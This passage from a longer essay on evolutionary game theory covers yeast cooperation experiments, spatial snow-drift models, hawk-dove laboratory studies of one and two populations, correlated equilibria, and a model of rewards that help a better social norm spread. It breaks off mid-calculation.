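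MacLean and colleagues' explanation is that yeast wastes sugar when sugar is plentiful. A plate full of producers turns its sucrose into a high, brief spike of glucose, which the cells use inefficiently. Replacing some producers with non-producers makes the spike lower and longer. Producers also adjust their enzyme output to the glucose around them rather than the sucrose left to split, so they keep making the enzyme after the sucrose is gone.

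In the team's mathematical model, the mixture does best only if the cells waste abundant sugar, make invertase at the wrong times and are imperfectly mixed. If any one of these conditions is missing, pure producers do best. The team could test two of the conditions. The mixture's advantage vanished on plates with only 0.01% sucrose, where cells waste little or no sugar, and in vigorously shaken flasks, where cells are well mixed. The textbook game assumes good mixing, so the exception is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

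MacLean and colleagues express their result as the condition that S + T exceeds 2R. That would explain why some mixture beats pure cooperation, but not why their model predicts that the population at equilibrium outgrows pure producers. With fixed snow-drift payoffs this is impossible, since the average payoff at equilibrium is always below R. They concede that pairwise payoffs are too crude here, since costs and benefits both change with the mixture. Selection also favors whichever strain multiplies faster while the sugar lasts, whereas the group's success is measured by the number of cells when the sugar is gone. Even in this model, the mixture that selection produces doesn't have the highest yield.

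### When the population can shrink

Replicator dynamics tracks each strategy's share of the population but not the population's size. The early yeast experiments also largely left out changes in size, because the experimenters started every growth cycle at the same density. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, let the density vary. Each day they diluted their cultures 667-fold into fresh sucrose and let them regrow, so a culture that had grown badly began the next day with fewer cells. The two strains glowed in different colors so that a machine could count them.

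They followed 60 cultures with different starting densities and shares of producers for five days, or about 50 generations. On a plot of density against the producers' share, many of the cultures spiraled in toward an equilibrium with 8.6% producers. In a dense culture with plenty of producers, sugar is abundant and non-producers grow faster. Eventually there are too few producers to feed the culture, and density falls. In a sparse culture, the little sugar that a producer keeps for itself matters more, so producers recover, and density recovers with them.

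Cultures that started too sparse died out, even as producers made up a growing share of the remaining cells, so the starting density matters. Gore's earlier remark holds for the starting shares when the experimenter keeps density fixed, but a population that has to maintain its own numbers can die out even while selection favors its cooperators.

At equilibrium the mixed cultures were almost as dense as pure producers, with about 58,000 cells per microliter against 60,000, so judging them by average output would miss how much more vulnerable they were to sudden dilution. When Sanchez and Gore diluted six cultures of each kind 32,000-fold for a single day, all six pure cultures recovered and all six mixed ones went extinct. When they raised the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold in one step, only one of six mixed cultures survived, but all six survived when the same increase came in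 two steps ten days apart.

A population collapse can also help producers. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, engineered bacteria that share a compound they need to survive a lethal stress. When cheats spread, the population crashed, and the crash could rescue cooperation where space limited mixing. In 2025, *Density-dependent feedback limits the spread of beta-lactamase mutants* reported coexistence among bacteria whose enzymes destroy an antibiotic and so also protect their neighbors. Its model predicted the coexistence from separately measured properties of each strain, which is a stronger test than fitting parameters to the competition itself.

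It is doubtful that wild yeast plays this game. MacLean and colleagues cite evidence that roughly 10% of strains don't secrete invertase. But *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast* (Bozdag and Greig, 2014) examined 110 strains from natural habitats and found that every one made the enzyme. The only variants were three strains from sucrose-rich nectar, which carried extra copies of the gene and made more invertase. That looks like adaptation to the local food supply rather than cheating.

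### Neighbors on a grid

In a shaken flask, any cell can feed any other, but in many other settings individuals interact mainly with their neighbors. Theorists long expected this to favor cooperation, and in the prisoner's dilemma it does. Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in 1992 that cooperators on a grid can survive in clusters whose inner members interact only with other cooperators.

Hauert and Doebeli found that limiting play to neighbors often hinders the evolution of cooperation in the snow-drift game (*Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game*, 2004). In *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, Hauert describes a version on a 100 by 100 grid, where each player plays against the four adjacent ones. The computer picks a player at random, then one of that player's neighbors. If the neighbor has earned more, the player copies the neighbor's strategy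 with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings.

In a well-mixed population the cooperating share would be 1 − k, where k is the measure of cost from the scaled game. The grid raises cooperation only when k is very small, and lowers it for most values. Near the point where cooperators die out on the grid, they make up about 20% of its population, compared with 40% of a well-mixed one. Above a k of roughly 0.68, no cooperators survive on the grid, although they would still make up almost a third of a well-mixed population at that value.

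When k = 0.5, the payoffs are R = 1, S = 0.5, T = 1.5 and P = 0. A lone cooperator surrounded by four defectors earns 4 × 0.5 = 2, while each of those defectors earns 1.5. The defectors therefore tend to copy the cooperator, and a branch starts to grow. The cooperator at the tip of the branch has one cooperating neighbor and three defecting ones, so it earns 2.5. The defector directly ahead of it has no other cooperating neighbor, so it earns 1.5 and is likely to start cooperating. A defector in the corner between two branches has two cooperating neighbors and earns 3, more than the cooperator at the tip, so it keeps defecting, and a less successful cooperator beside it may copy it.

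Branches of cooperators therefore lengthen while the gaps between them stay open. *Cooperate with thy neighbour?* (Taylor and Day, 2004), a commentary published alongside the original paper, contrasts these branches with the rounded clusters that form in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators inside a rounded cluster are sheltered from defectors, whereas a branch has defectors along both sides. The incentive to differ from one's neighbors keeps cooperators alive in a mixed population, but on the grid it also arranges them in a shape that is easy to exploit.

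The lone cooperator's payoff also gives a rough estimate of when cooperation fails. It earns 4(1 − k) and its neighbors each earn 1 + k, so it earns less than they do once k exceeds 0.6. The simulated limit is somewhat higher because, as Hauert notes, larger patches of cooperators survive at higher k.

### How much depends on the rule for copying

Doebeli and Hauert wrote in 2005 that the finding held across different neighborhood sizes and update rules, the procedures by which one player's choice replaces another's. Later work, including Hauert's own, doesn't support the claim about update rules.

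Hauert's 2006 simulations used groups of five on a grid and payoffs that would give 50% cooperators in a well-mixed population. In one case, copying a more successful neighbor reduced cooperators to about a third. With the same payoffs, two other rules raised cooperation above 50%. Under the first, a player's chance of reproducing depends on its payoff, and its offspring replaces a random neighbor. Under the second, a random player dies and its neighbors compete for the empty site. Hauert argues that the second rule helps because two competitors on opposite sides of an empty site usually aren't neighbors, so the cooperator hasn't been helping its rival.

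*Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) compared update rules across a wide range of two-player games and concluded that the grid's effect is "highly dependent on the update rule". When every player copies the most successful player nearby, the grid promotes cooperation in the snow-drift game too. The grid helped cooperation under every rule only in games like the stag hunt. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) adds that Doebeli himself, with Timothy Killingback, had earlier reported that a grid helped doves in the hawk-dove game.

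All of these rules fit awkwardly with a game that rewards difference, because copying and local reproduction both put players with the same strategy next to each other, and the payoffs penalize that. People who could work out their best reply would do the opposite of their neighbors. So the grid results apply most directly to organisms that leave offspring nearby, or to people who imitate successful neighbors without asking why they succeeded.

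### Yeast against the grid

Yeast does leave its offspring nearby, and Gore's 2010 abstract reports that spatial structure "always aids" cooperation in the experimental snow-drift game, openly disagreeing with Hauert and Doebeli. The abstract gives no measurements, so "always" deserves some caution, but data from MacLean and colleagues also suggest that spatial structure helps cooperators. They estimated an equilibrium of 38% producers on plates where the strains were better mixed and 46% where they were more separated.

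The two findings can both be right. The grid model fixes what a cooperator gets from each neighbor, whereas sugar spreads gradually, and a producer surrounded by other producers receives more of what they release. In Gore and colleagues' model, this would act like an increase in ε, the fraction of sugar a producer keeps. With c at 0.01, raising ε from 1% to 2% lifts the equilibrium share of producers from about 10% to about 24%. This is only an analogy, since the model does not include space, but it shows that a slight bias in who gets the sugar could have a large effect.

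The payoffs for yeast may also fall in the range where even a grid helps cooperation. *Evolutionary game theory* finds that, under both update rules it compares, a grid favors cooperation when T is low and harms it when T is high. In the yeast example above, T is less than 1% higher than R because a cell saves very little by not making invertase. Defectors along the edge of a cluster of cooperators therefore have only a small advantage.

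Players on the grid also never move. Yao, Xu and Cooney (2025), in *Pattern Formation in Agent-Based and PDE Models for Evolutionary Games*, simulated hawks and doves that wander among patches, in populations that can grow or shrink. When hawks wandered faster than doves, the two formed uneven patterns across the patches, and both the total population and the average payoff of each type rose. When the animals instead headed for patches with higher payoffs, and doves were better at this than hawks, patterns formed again, but the average payoff fell below the well-mixed level.

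## People in the laboratory: one population or two

In the cases so far, all the players have belonged to a single population. Many human encounters are instead between members of two groups, as when buyers bargain with sellers or tenants with landlords. Even if the hawk-dove payoffs stay the same, evolutionary game theory predicts a different result. Everyone in one group should end up playing hawk, and everyone in the other should end up playing dove.

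### Hawks and doves in Santa Cruz

In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) tested this prediction on undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz. They ran seven sessions with 12 students each and one with 10. They set V = 12 and C = 18 and added 3 to every payoff, so a hawk earned 15 against a dove and 0 against another hawk, while a dove earned 3 against a hawk and 9 against another dove. In the mixed equilibrium, the share of hawks is V/C, or two thirds.

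Each session had 20 periods of 120 seconds. At the start of each period, the computer randomly assigned every student an action, labeled A or B so that the words "hawk" and "dove" wouldn't influence anyone. Students could then switch whenever they liked, and they earned points at a rate that depended on what the others were doing at that moment. In ten of the periods, each student played against everyone else in the session. In the other ten, the computer divided the students into two equal groups, and each student played only against the other group. The instructions mentioned both arrangements, but the students never learned which one was in use.

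| At the end of a period | One population, predicted | One population, measured | Two populations, predicted | Two populations, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks among all players | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Gap in hawk share between the two groups | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Points earned, as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| Inequality (Gini coefficient) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

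The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person gets everything. In a single population, the two "groups" are arbitrary halves of the session, so the predicted gap of 21 points arises by chance.

With one population, the students reached the mixed equilibrium within seconds and stayed near it, even though it wasted almost half of the available points. With two populations, the same students drifted apart until one group had about 88% hawks and the other about 28%, and the separation was still growing when the periods ended. An earlier experiment by Friedman had found much less separation. Its players chose simultaneously for 10 to 16 rounds, and the two groups came within one player of full separation in only 14% of cases. Slow convergence may explain much of the difference, since the Santa Cruz students could revise their choices hundreds of times.

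The one-population periods also provide evidence on whether a mixture consists of people who each stick to one action or people who randomize. Oprea and colleagues found that many students mostly played one action, rather than every student playing hawk about two thirds of the time. Only about 60% of students were using the better-paying action at any moment, because the two actions paid almost the same near the equilibrium. This figure rose to about 80% in the two-population periods, where choosing the wrong action lost students more.

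### Why two groups separate

Let x be the share of hawks in the first group and y the share in the second. Members of the first group meet only members of the second, so their payoffs depend on y rather than x. Replicator dynamics becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(V − Cy)/2

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(V − Cx)/2.

Each group's hawk share grows when the other group's share is below V/C and shrinks when it is above. Suppose the first group has 70% hawks and the second 63%. In the first group, a hawk averages 15 × 0.37 = 5.55 and a dove 9 − 6 × 0.63 = 5.22, so hawks spread. In the second, a hawk averages 4.5 and a dove 4.8, so doves spread. The seven-point gap between the groups therefore widens, which strengthens the incentives.

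The same thing happens to any small gap. Write p for V/C, and let u and w be small departures of x and y from p. To a close approximation,

du/dt = −λw and dw/dt = −λu, where λ = (C/2)p(1 − p).

Adding these equations shows that u + w shrinks at rate λ, and subtracting them shows that u − w grows at rate λ. If both groups have the same excess of hawks, both return toward p, but if one has more hawks than the other, the difference grows. The equilibrium is therefore a saddle point, with eigenvalues −λ and λ. With the students' payoffs, λ is 2. In a single population, x and y are the same number, so the difference stays at zero and the share of hawks returns to p.

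The gap stops growing when one group is all hawks and the other all doves. The hawks earn 15 and would earn 9 by switching, while the doves earn 3 and would earn 0 by switching. Nobody fights, so the total is as high as it can be, but the hawks earn five times as much as the doves.

Chance can decide which side that is. The random actions at the start of a period sometimes put one group above two thirds hawks and the other below. The group that had been more hawkish in the previous period was more hawkish again in 17 of 19 cases when this random start favored it, but in only 9 of 20 when the start favored the other group. So a random start unrelated to the students' characters could reverse which group got the better deal, although history mattered more when the start didn't clearly favor either group.

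In later two-population periods, hawk play first jumped in both groups, so not everyone accepted the worse deal at once. Oprea and colleagues suggest that the groups were briefly carrying on vendettas. Some increase would be expected even without vendettas, because the random start put both groups near 50% hawks, where playing hawk pays better in either group.

### Owners and intruders

Having two separate groups can break the symmetry between players, but so can a single population whose members notice a difference between their roles in each encounter. Maynard Smith's best-known example is the "bourgeois" strategy of playing hawk if you reached the resource first and dove if you arrived second. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, point out that a population choosing among such role-dependent strategies behaves essentially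 like two populations, one of first arrivals and one of latecomers.

With the Santa Cruz payoffs, two bourgeois players who are equally likely to arrive first average (15 + 3)/2 = 9. In a population at the mixed equilibrium, everyone earns 5, including the first bourgeois player to appear. But against a bourgeois player, someone who plays hawk two thirds of the time averages 7, compared with 9 for another bourgeois player. Bourgeois players therefore spread once they begin to meet each other. The mixture was evolutionarily stable only because the available strategies did not depend on who arrived first.

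The opposite rule, under which latecomers attack and owners retreat, would be just as stable with these payoffs. Either rule can hold even if the owner is no stronger than the latecomer and values the resource no more. As with the drivers' downhill rule, each player only has to expect the other to follow the rule.

The ownership rule is also much fairer than two fixed groups, because an animal that arrives second in one encounter may arrive first in another. Over many encounters, each animal averages about 9. A seller who never becomes a buyer can't make up for low payoffs by switching roles.

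### Following a signal

A traffic light assigns roles without any history or ownership. A driver who sees red does best to stop, provided the cross traffic has green and will go. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A device draws a combination of actions at random and shows each player only their own action. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if every player does best by following their instruction when the others follow theirs.

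*Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) gives an example with T = 9, R = 7, S = 3 and P = 0. In the mixed equilibrium, players cooperate 60% of the time and their average payoff is 5.4. If a public coin toss decides who defects and who cooperates, their average payoff is (9 + 3)/2 = 6.

A private signal can work even better. Suppose a mediator draws one of three cards at random. One card assigns defection to the first player and cooperation to the second, another reverses these roles, and the third assigns cooperation to both. The mediator tells each player only that player's own action.

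A player told to defect knows that the partner will cooperate, and so earns 9 by obeying but would earn only 7 by cooperating. A player told to cooperate knows only that the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Obeying then yields an average of (7 + 3)/2 = 5, while defecting yields (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5, so obeying is still better. The average payoff across the three cards is (9 + 3 + 7)/3, or about 6.33. The mediator must keep the card hidden, because a player who saw the third card, which tells both players to cooperate, would defect to earn 9 instead of 7.

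Duffy and Feltovich had people play this game repeatedly with changing partners and gave them private recommendations in half of the rounds. They compared four methods of drawing the recommendations and announced each method to the players.

| Recommendations | Both defect | One defects, one cooperates | Both cooperate | Average payoff if everyone obeys | Correlated equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
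| "Nash" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6 | Yes |
| "Good" | 0% | 67% | 33% | 6.33 | Yes |
| "Bad" | 20% | 80% | 0% | 4.8 | Yes |
| "Very good" | 0% | 20% | 80% | 6.8 | No |

Without recommendations, the players stayed fairly close to the mixed equilibrium. They followed the "Nash" and "good" recommendations more often than the "bad" and "very good" ones, but they sometimes disobeyed in every version. The "very good" recommendations offered the highest payoffs, but a player told to cooperate could expect 8 from defecting and only 6.56 from obeying. It is harder to explain why players followed the "bad" ones less often, because obeying them was the best choice for anyone who trusted the partner to obey as well. Players apparently trust each other to follow a signal only if it improves on what they would get without it.

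Distrust between players also reduced cooperation with recommendations in an earlier experiment. In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) recommended moves to subjects in a similar game, and the subjects followed them about 80% of the time. They earned well over the mixed-equilibrium payoff, but less than they would have earned by always following the recommendations. When subjects played against robots that always obeyed, the intended equilibrium emerged, even when the robots' earnings went to other people. So the subjects had been reluctant because they doubted their human partners, not because they disliked unequal payoffs.

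Pairs who meet repeatedly can sometimes coordinate without a signal. In *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium* (Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues, 2022), pairs played a long series of Chicken games. When players knew little about each other but could see what their other action would have earned, average play came close to the unequal outcome, in which one player gives way. In other versions, many pairs settled on mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of a single game, but players who will meet again have more to lose by breaking the pattern.

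### Who gets the better role

The economist Ken Binmore uses games like these to explain social contracts. In *Natural Justice* (2005), he treats a social contract as a society's shared understanding of which equilibrium to play. No outside power enforces the contract, so it lasts only if each person does best by keeping to it while the others do. In a hawk-dove game, the contract settles who insists and who gives way.

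Many such assignments are stable, and some are very unfair. To choose among them, Binmore follows the philosopher John Rawls in asking what people would agree to if they didn't know which role they would have. With the Santa Cruz payoffs, a person equally likely to be on either side could expect an average of 9 from the separated outcome, and might accept it. But Binmore objects that someone who then turns out to be a dove, earning 3, has no reason to honor the imaginary coin toss that assigned the roles and can ask for another. This objection favors arrangements that people would still accept after learning their roles. Taking turns is an obvious candidate, and people who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain it.

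In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), the philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor explains why real societies often end up with fixed roles anyway. People sometimes need to do different things, as in dividing up household work, and a visible category such as gender gives them a way to settle who does what. They learn from experience or imitation what works with members of each category, and small accidental differences grow until members of one category regularly take the better role. This doesn't require prejudice or any difference in ability. The convention persists partly because it prevents damaging clashes.

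In the snow-drift game, members of the losing group earn S, which is less than everyone earns at the mixed equilibrium, so they would be better off if nobody could see the category. In the Santa Cruz game, they earn 3 when the category is visible and would earn 5 if it were not. At Sugden's crossroads, even a group that always had to give way would earn more than at the mixed equilibrium, because S is larger than R, though it would still earn less than the group that never had to.

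The Santa Cruz experiment supports O'Connor's claim that inequality can arise without prejudice, since the students didn't know that there were two groups. But each student played only against members of the other group, whereas men and women, or a majority and a minority, also deal with people in their own category.

### Meetings inside and across groups

Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, combined the two arrangements. In their model, meetings with the other group have weight κ and meetings within one's own group have weight 1 − κ. A member of the first group then faces a hawk share of

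(1 − κ)x + κy.

Setting κ to 0 gives the one-population game, and setting it to 1 gives the two-population game.

Suppose both groups are at the mixed equilibrium, and then the first group's hawk share rises by one point while the second's falls by one. The hawk share that members of the first group face changes by (1 − κ) − κ, or 1 − 2κ points. If κ is below one half, they face more hawks than before, so hawk becomes a worse choice than dove and the gap between the groups closes. If κ is above one half, they face fewer hawks, and the gap widens. The mixed equilibrium is therefore stable as long as people interact mostly within their own group.

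Complete separation, with one group all hawks and the other all doves, requires a larger κ. A dove then faces a hawk share of κ, and does best to remain a dove only if κ exceeds V/C. With V = 12 and C = 18 again, that threshold is two thirds. When κ is between one half and two thirds, the model has a third outcome, in which one group is all hawks and the other is mixed. At κ = 0.6, for example, the hawk share y in the mixed group settles where 0.6 + 0.4y = 2/3, so one sixth of that group are hawks.

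Benndorf and colleagues tested six values of κ on 144 participants in Düsseldorf, in six sessions of two groups of 12 each. Periods lasted 210 seconds, and the screen showed the hawk share in each group. Over the last minute, the two groups' hawk shares differed by at most 13 points in every session with κ at 0, 0.2 or 0.4. At κ = 1 the difference averaged 93 points, much more than in Santa Cruz, perhaps because players had more time and could see both groups.

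The results were less clear at intermediate values of κ. At κ = 0.6, where the model predicts a gap of 83 points, three sessions had gaps of 31, 37 and 65 points, and the other three stayed around 15. At κ = 0.8, where it predicts complete separation, the gap reached only 45 points in one session and between 70 and 95 in the rest. So the change from one pattern to the other occurred roughly where the theory predicts, but at different values of κ in different sessions.

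Most of the remaining disagreement at κ = 1 came from the dovish groups. The hawkish groups were at least 96% hawks, but several of the dovish groups were almost 20% hawks. Benndorf and colleagues think that some people in the losing group kept playing hawk in the hope of pushing both groups toward the opposite equilibrium. This hope had some basis, since in some sessions at κ = 0.8 the two groups switched places several times as the more hawkish one.

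Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk dove game*, offer a simpler explanation: people sometimes choose the worse action by mistake. Random errors pull behavior toward an even split, which would make separation less extreme. They would also push the hawk share below a mixed equilibrium of two thirds, as happened in Düsseldorf. The two explanations are compatible, but errors alone don't explain the lead changing hands as naturally. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) later tested 48 variants of coupled games and again found the theory largely right, with some systematic deviations.

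The threshold of one half depends on people using the same action with everyone. That assumption makes sense if group membership is invisible, or if a firm can't change its management style from one partner to the next. But O'Connor's categories are visible, so people can give way to outsiders while behaving differently within their own group. An unequal convention between groups could therefore arise even if most meetings took place within them.

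### Learning from a few encounters

All participants in the Santa Cruz and Düsseldorf experiments could continuously see how well each action was doing, information that a person selling a house doesn't have. Arigapudi and colleagues note that buyers and sellers often split the gains fairly evenly and that bargaining often fails, neither of which fits an outcome in which one side always gives way. They show that limited information could explain this mismatch.

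In one version of their model, players occasionally reconsider by trying each action a few times against new opponents and keeping the one with the higher average payoff. Suppose that, with the Santa Cruz payoffs, the groups have almost separated, but 1% of each group still plays the other group's usual action. A player in the hawkish group tries each action twice. Usually hawk earns 15 both times and dove earns 9. But about 2% of the time, the player meets a hawk in one of the two hawk trials, so hawk averages 7.5 and the player becomes a dove.

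In the dovish group, dove usually earns 3 and hawk earns 0. Again there is about a 2% chance that a player meets a rare dove in one hawk trial, which raises hawk's average to 7.5, so the player switches to hawk. When 1% of each group are exceptions, about 2% of the players who reconsider in the other group become exceptions too. The exceptions multiply until the separation breaks down, and for these payoffs both groups end up with about 58% hawks.

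That is not a Nash equilibrium, because hawks earn about 6.3 and doves 5.5, but two trials are too few for players to learn this reliably. Players average 6, which is more than the 5 they would get at the mixed equilibrium and less than the 9 they would get if the groups separated.

A third trial reverses the result in this game. One unlucky meeting now leaves hawk with an average of 10, still more than the 9 that dove earns, so players in the hawkish group keep playing hawk. Because no new doves appear in that group, players in the other group have no lucky meetings to learn from, and the groups stay separated.

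Arigapudi and colleagues checked 360 combinations of payoffs and sample sizes by computer. When players learned from payoffs in this way, the groups separated in about half of the cases and settled at the same mixture in about 40%. When players instead observed a few opponents' actions and worked out the best reply, the groups separated in 90%. These percentages depend on which combinations they tested, so they don't estimate how often real groups separate.

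Under the second kind of learning, the mixture survives only if people differ in how much they observe. In one example, V is 95% of C, 30% of players observe two opponents, and the rest observe 50. The two groups then reach the same mixture from about 88% of possible starting points. If everyone observes the same number of opponents, two or more, the groups always separate. The published successor, *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics* (Arigapudi and Heller, 2025), is mainly about learning from payoffs, where the case for a stable mixture is stronger.

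The laboratory results don't contradict this theory, because players saw exactly the information that the theory assumes they lack. Arigapudi and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with players who see only what their own opponent does. They predict that the two groups would often remain alike, particularly when V is close to C.

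## Rewarding a minority norm: when a better norm can take over

In the games so far, the gain from being different was built into the situation. Lütz and colleagues add a reward for being different to a stag hunt, a game in which people gain by doing what others do. Their population has settled on the worse of two norms, and they ask whether the reward could move everyone to the better one.

Norms range from harmless ones, such as American or British spelling, to harmful ones, such as foot-binding in rural China (both examples are from *Awareness in collective decision-making*, Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026). Everyone may gain if everybody switches to a better norm, but whoever switches first loses out. In the paper's simplest model, two people who share the old norm get 1 each, two who share the new one get 1 + a each, and people who differ get nothing. Adopting the new norm is worthwhile only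 if at least 1/(2 + a) of the people you deal with already follow it. Even if the new norm is worth twice as much as the old one (a = 1), at least a third of them must already follow it.

Other writers have modeled social contracts with the prisoner's dilemma or the hawk-dove game. Lütz and colleagues think the prisoner's dilemma fits badly because its only equilibrium is for everyone to defect, so it can't explain why people keep to a good contract. In Binmore's hawk-dove version, the contract is an assignment of roles. In a stag hunt, each contract is a strategy that everyone can adopt, so the game suits a question about how a group moves from one contract to another.

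### Adding the reward to the stag hunt

Here A is the better norm and B is the current one. The full model divides people into several groups, but its main results also appear in a single well-mixed group where everyone plays two games at once, the stag hunt and a snow-drift game that represents the diversity incentive. A person's total payoff is their stag hunt payoff plus their snow-drift payoff multiplied by a weight α.

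| A person's norm, and the partner's | Stag hunt | Reward | Stag hunt, paper's values | Reward, paper's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, and the partner A | 1 | α | 1 | α |
| A, and the partner B | −δ | αδ′ | −0.1 | 0.5α |
| B, and the partner A | 1 − r | α(1 + r′) | 0.5 | 2α |
| B, and the partner B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the stag hunt, r is what a person gains by following A when the partner does too, and δ is what a person loses by following A when the partner follows B. In the abstract of the final version, published in the journal *Games* in 2023, Lütz and colleagues attribute such losses to sanctions on people who don't conform. The paper's values are r = 0.5, δ = 0.1, r′ = 1 and δ′ = 0.5.

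To see which norm spreads, compare A and B against the same partner. If the partner follows B, choosing A instead of B changes a person's payoff by αδ′ − δ. If the partner follows A, it changes the payoff by r − αr′. When a share x of the population follows A, the average advantage of A over B is therefore

x(r − αr′) + (1 − x)(αδ′ − δ).

People in the model learn by imitation. A randomly chosen person compares payoffs with someone else and may copy that person's norm, with a probability that rises with the difference in payoff. In a large group this gives

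dx/dt = x(1 − x) sinh(A's advantage).

The hyperbolic sine, sinh, has the same sign as A's advantage, so A spreads or shrinks under the same conditions as in replicator dynamics, but at a different speed.

### From a barrier to a takeover to a mixture

With the paper's values, A's advantage is x(0.5 − α) + (1 − x)(0.5α − 0.1).

Without a reward, this is zero at x = 1/6, so the invasion barrier is one sixth. If 10% of people follow A, they earn 0.04 less than everyone else, and A dies out. If 25% follow it, they earn 0.05 more, and A spreads to everyone. Lütz and colleagues write that only a "massive conversion" would change the norm without an incentive, but here converting just over one person in six is enough.

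A weak reward lowers the barrier but doesn't remove it. At α = 0.1, the barrier is 1/9. A weak reward can therefore be enough if some people have already switched to A. If 10% of the population already follows A, for example, α = 0.12 is enough.

At α = 0.2, the reward for following A among followers of B is 0.1, which exactly cancels the loss, and the barrier reaches zero. When α is between 0.2 and 0.5, followers of A earn more than followers of B at every share, so the combined game is a harmony game and A spreads from any starting share to the whole population. People in this model can only copy a norm that someone else already follows, so at least one person must follow A at the start.

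Above 0.5, the reward is so large that when nearly everyone follows A, a person gains by going back to B. The combined game is now a snow-drift game, and its mixed equilibrium is

x* = (0.5α − 0.1)/(1.5α − 0.6).

The last column of the table below gives the average payoff from the stag hunt, excluding the reward, which someone presumably has to fund.

| Weight of the reward, α | What happens to A | Stag-hunt payoff if A starts out very rare |
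|---|---|---|
| 0 | Needs more than 16.7% to spread | 0 |
| 0.1 | Needs more than 11.1% to spread | 0 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.5 | Spreads to everyone | 1 |
| 0.6 | Settles at 66.7% | 0.53 |
| 1 | Settles at 44.4% | 0.30 |
| Very large | Settles near 33.3% | 0.20 |

For other values, the range that lets A take over is

δ/δ′ < α < r/r′.

Too strong a reward reduces what people gain from the better norm. At α = 1, almost half of the population follows the better norm, but people get less than a third of what they would if everyone followed it, because most meetings still involve at least one follower of B.

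*Changing the Game* (Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman, 2026) describes a similar lower limit for reforms in general. It assumes that a society stays at its old equilibrium as long as it remains an equilibrium. In one example, two people who keep an old practice get 3 each, two who adopt a new one get 5 each, and someone who adopts it alone gets 1. A subsidy of less than 2 for adopting the new practice would leave the old equilibrium in place. The paper concludes that removing or replacing the old option can work much better than changing its price.

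In the model of Lütz and colleagues, universal B likewise stops being an equilibrium when α exceeds δ/δ′. A smaller reward still helps by reducing the number of early adopters that A needs. Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues rule out this benefit by assumption, which is reasonable if nobody will try the new norm until they gain from it, but too pessimistic if a few people will try it anyway.

### Why the reward helps A while paying B more

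When a follower of A meets a follower of B, the follower of A receives a reward of 0.5α and the follower of B receives 2α. Lütz and colleagues point this out to show that the incentive doesn't favor A, so it is odd that the reward helps A spread.

It does so because followers of the rare norm mostly meet people who follow the other norm, while followers of the common norm mostly meet each other. Suppose that 1% of the population follows A. Followers of A then receive an average reward of 0.01 × α + 0.99 × 0.5α, or 0.505α. Followers of B get 2α when they meet a follower of A, which happens in one meeting out of a hundred, and nothing when they meet each other, for an average of 0.02α. With α = 0.3, the reward adds about 0.15 to the average payoff of A and less than 0.01 to that of B. This turns A's deficit of 0.094 into a lead of about 0.05.

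The help runs out as A becomes more common. The reward contributes

α[0.5(1 − x) − x]

to A's advantage, which is positive below x = 1/3 and negative above it. Beyond one third, the reward works against A, and A keeps spreading only because it is now well ahead in the stag hunt. When 90% of people follow A, for example, the stag hunt alone gives A a lead of 0.44. With α = 0.3, the reward takes back about 0.26 of that, and A still leads by 0.185.

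At a share of one third, the reward favors neither norm, so A leads by 0.1 no matter how large α is. No reward with these proportions can therefore guarantee A a larger lead at every share. A weight of 0.4 guarantees a lead of at least 0.1 at every share, so it is the safest choice for an organizer who is unsure of the payoffs.

Comparing what the two people in a mixed pair receive doesn't show which norm will spread. Suppose the organizer pays α less to everyone whose partner follows A. Two followers of A who meet now get no reward, and a follower of B who meets a follower of A gets α instead of 2α. In a well-mixed group, followers of A and B are equally likely to have a partner who follows A, so both lose the same amount on average, and A's advantage stays the same whatever share of the group follows each norm. The organizer could keep cutting these payments until the follower of B received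 less than the follower of A in every mixed pair, and the norms would still spread as before.

The modified reward also fits the name "diversity incentive" better, since it rewards people only when they differ. It gives nothing to a population in which everyone follows A, whereas the original reward gives that population α per person in every meeting, close to the most it ever gives, even though no diversity is left.

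### When the reward helps the wrong norm

The range from δ/δ′ to r/r′ is empty if δ/δ′ is larger than r/r′. Lütz and colleagues don't emphasize this case, and the calculation below uses their model but isn't a result they report.

A diagram in *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* (Helbing and Johansson, 2010) shows what goes wrong. It places games on a plane with S − P on one axis and R − T on the other, so that the stag hunt, the snow-drift game, the harmony game and the prisoner's dilemma each fill one quadrant. As α increases, the combined game moves in a straight line from the stag hunt, where only R − T is positive, to the snow-drift game, where only S − P is positive.

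The line crosses one of the other two quarters on the way unless it runs exactly through the center. With the paper's values, S − P becomes positive before R − T becomes negative, so the line crosses the harmony game and A wins. If R − T becomes negative first, the line instead crosses the prisoner's dilemma, where A is cooperation, and B wins from every starting share.

Take r = 0.2 and δ = 0.4, and keep r′ = 1 and δ′ = 0.5. It now costs more to follow A alone, and there is less to gain by following A when others do. Without a reward, the invasion barrier is two thirds. A small reward raises it, to 78% at α = 0.1. For any α between 0.2 and 0.8, A dies out. At α = 0.5, for example, A's advantage is

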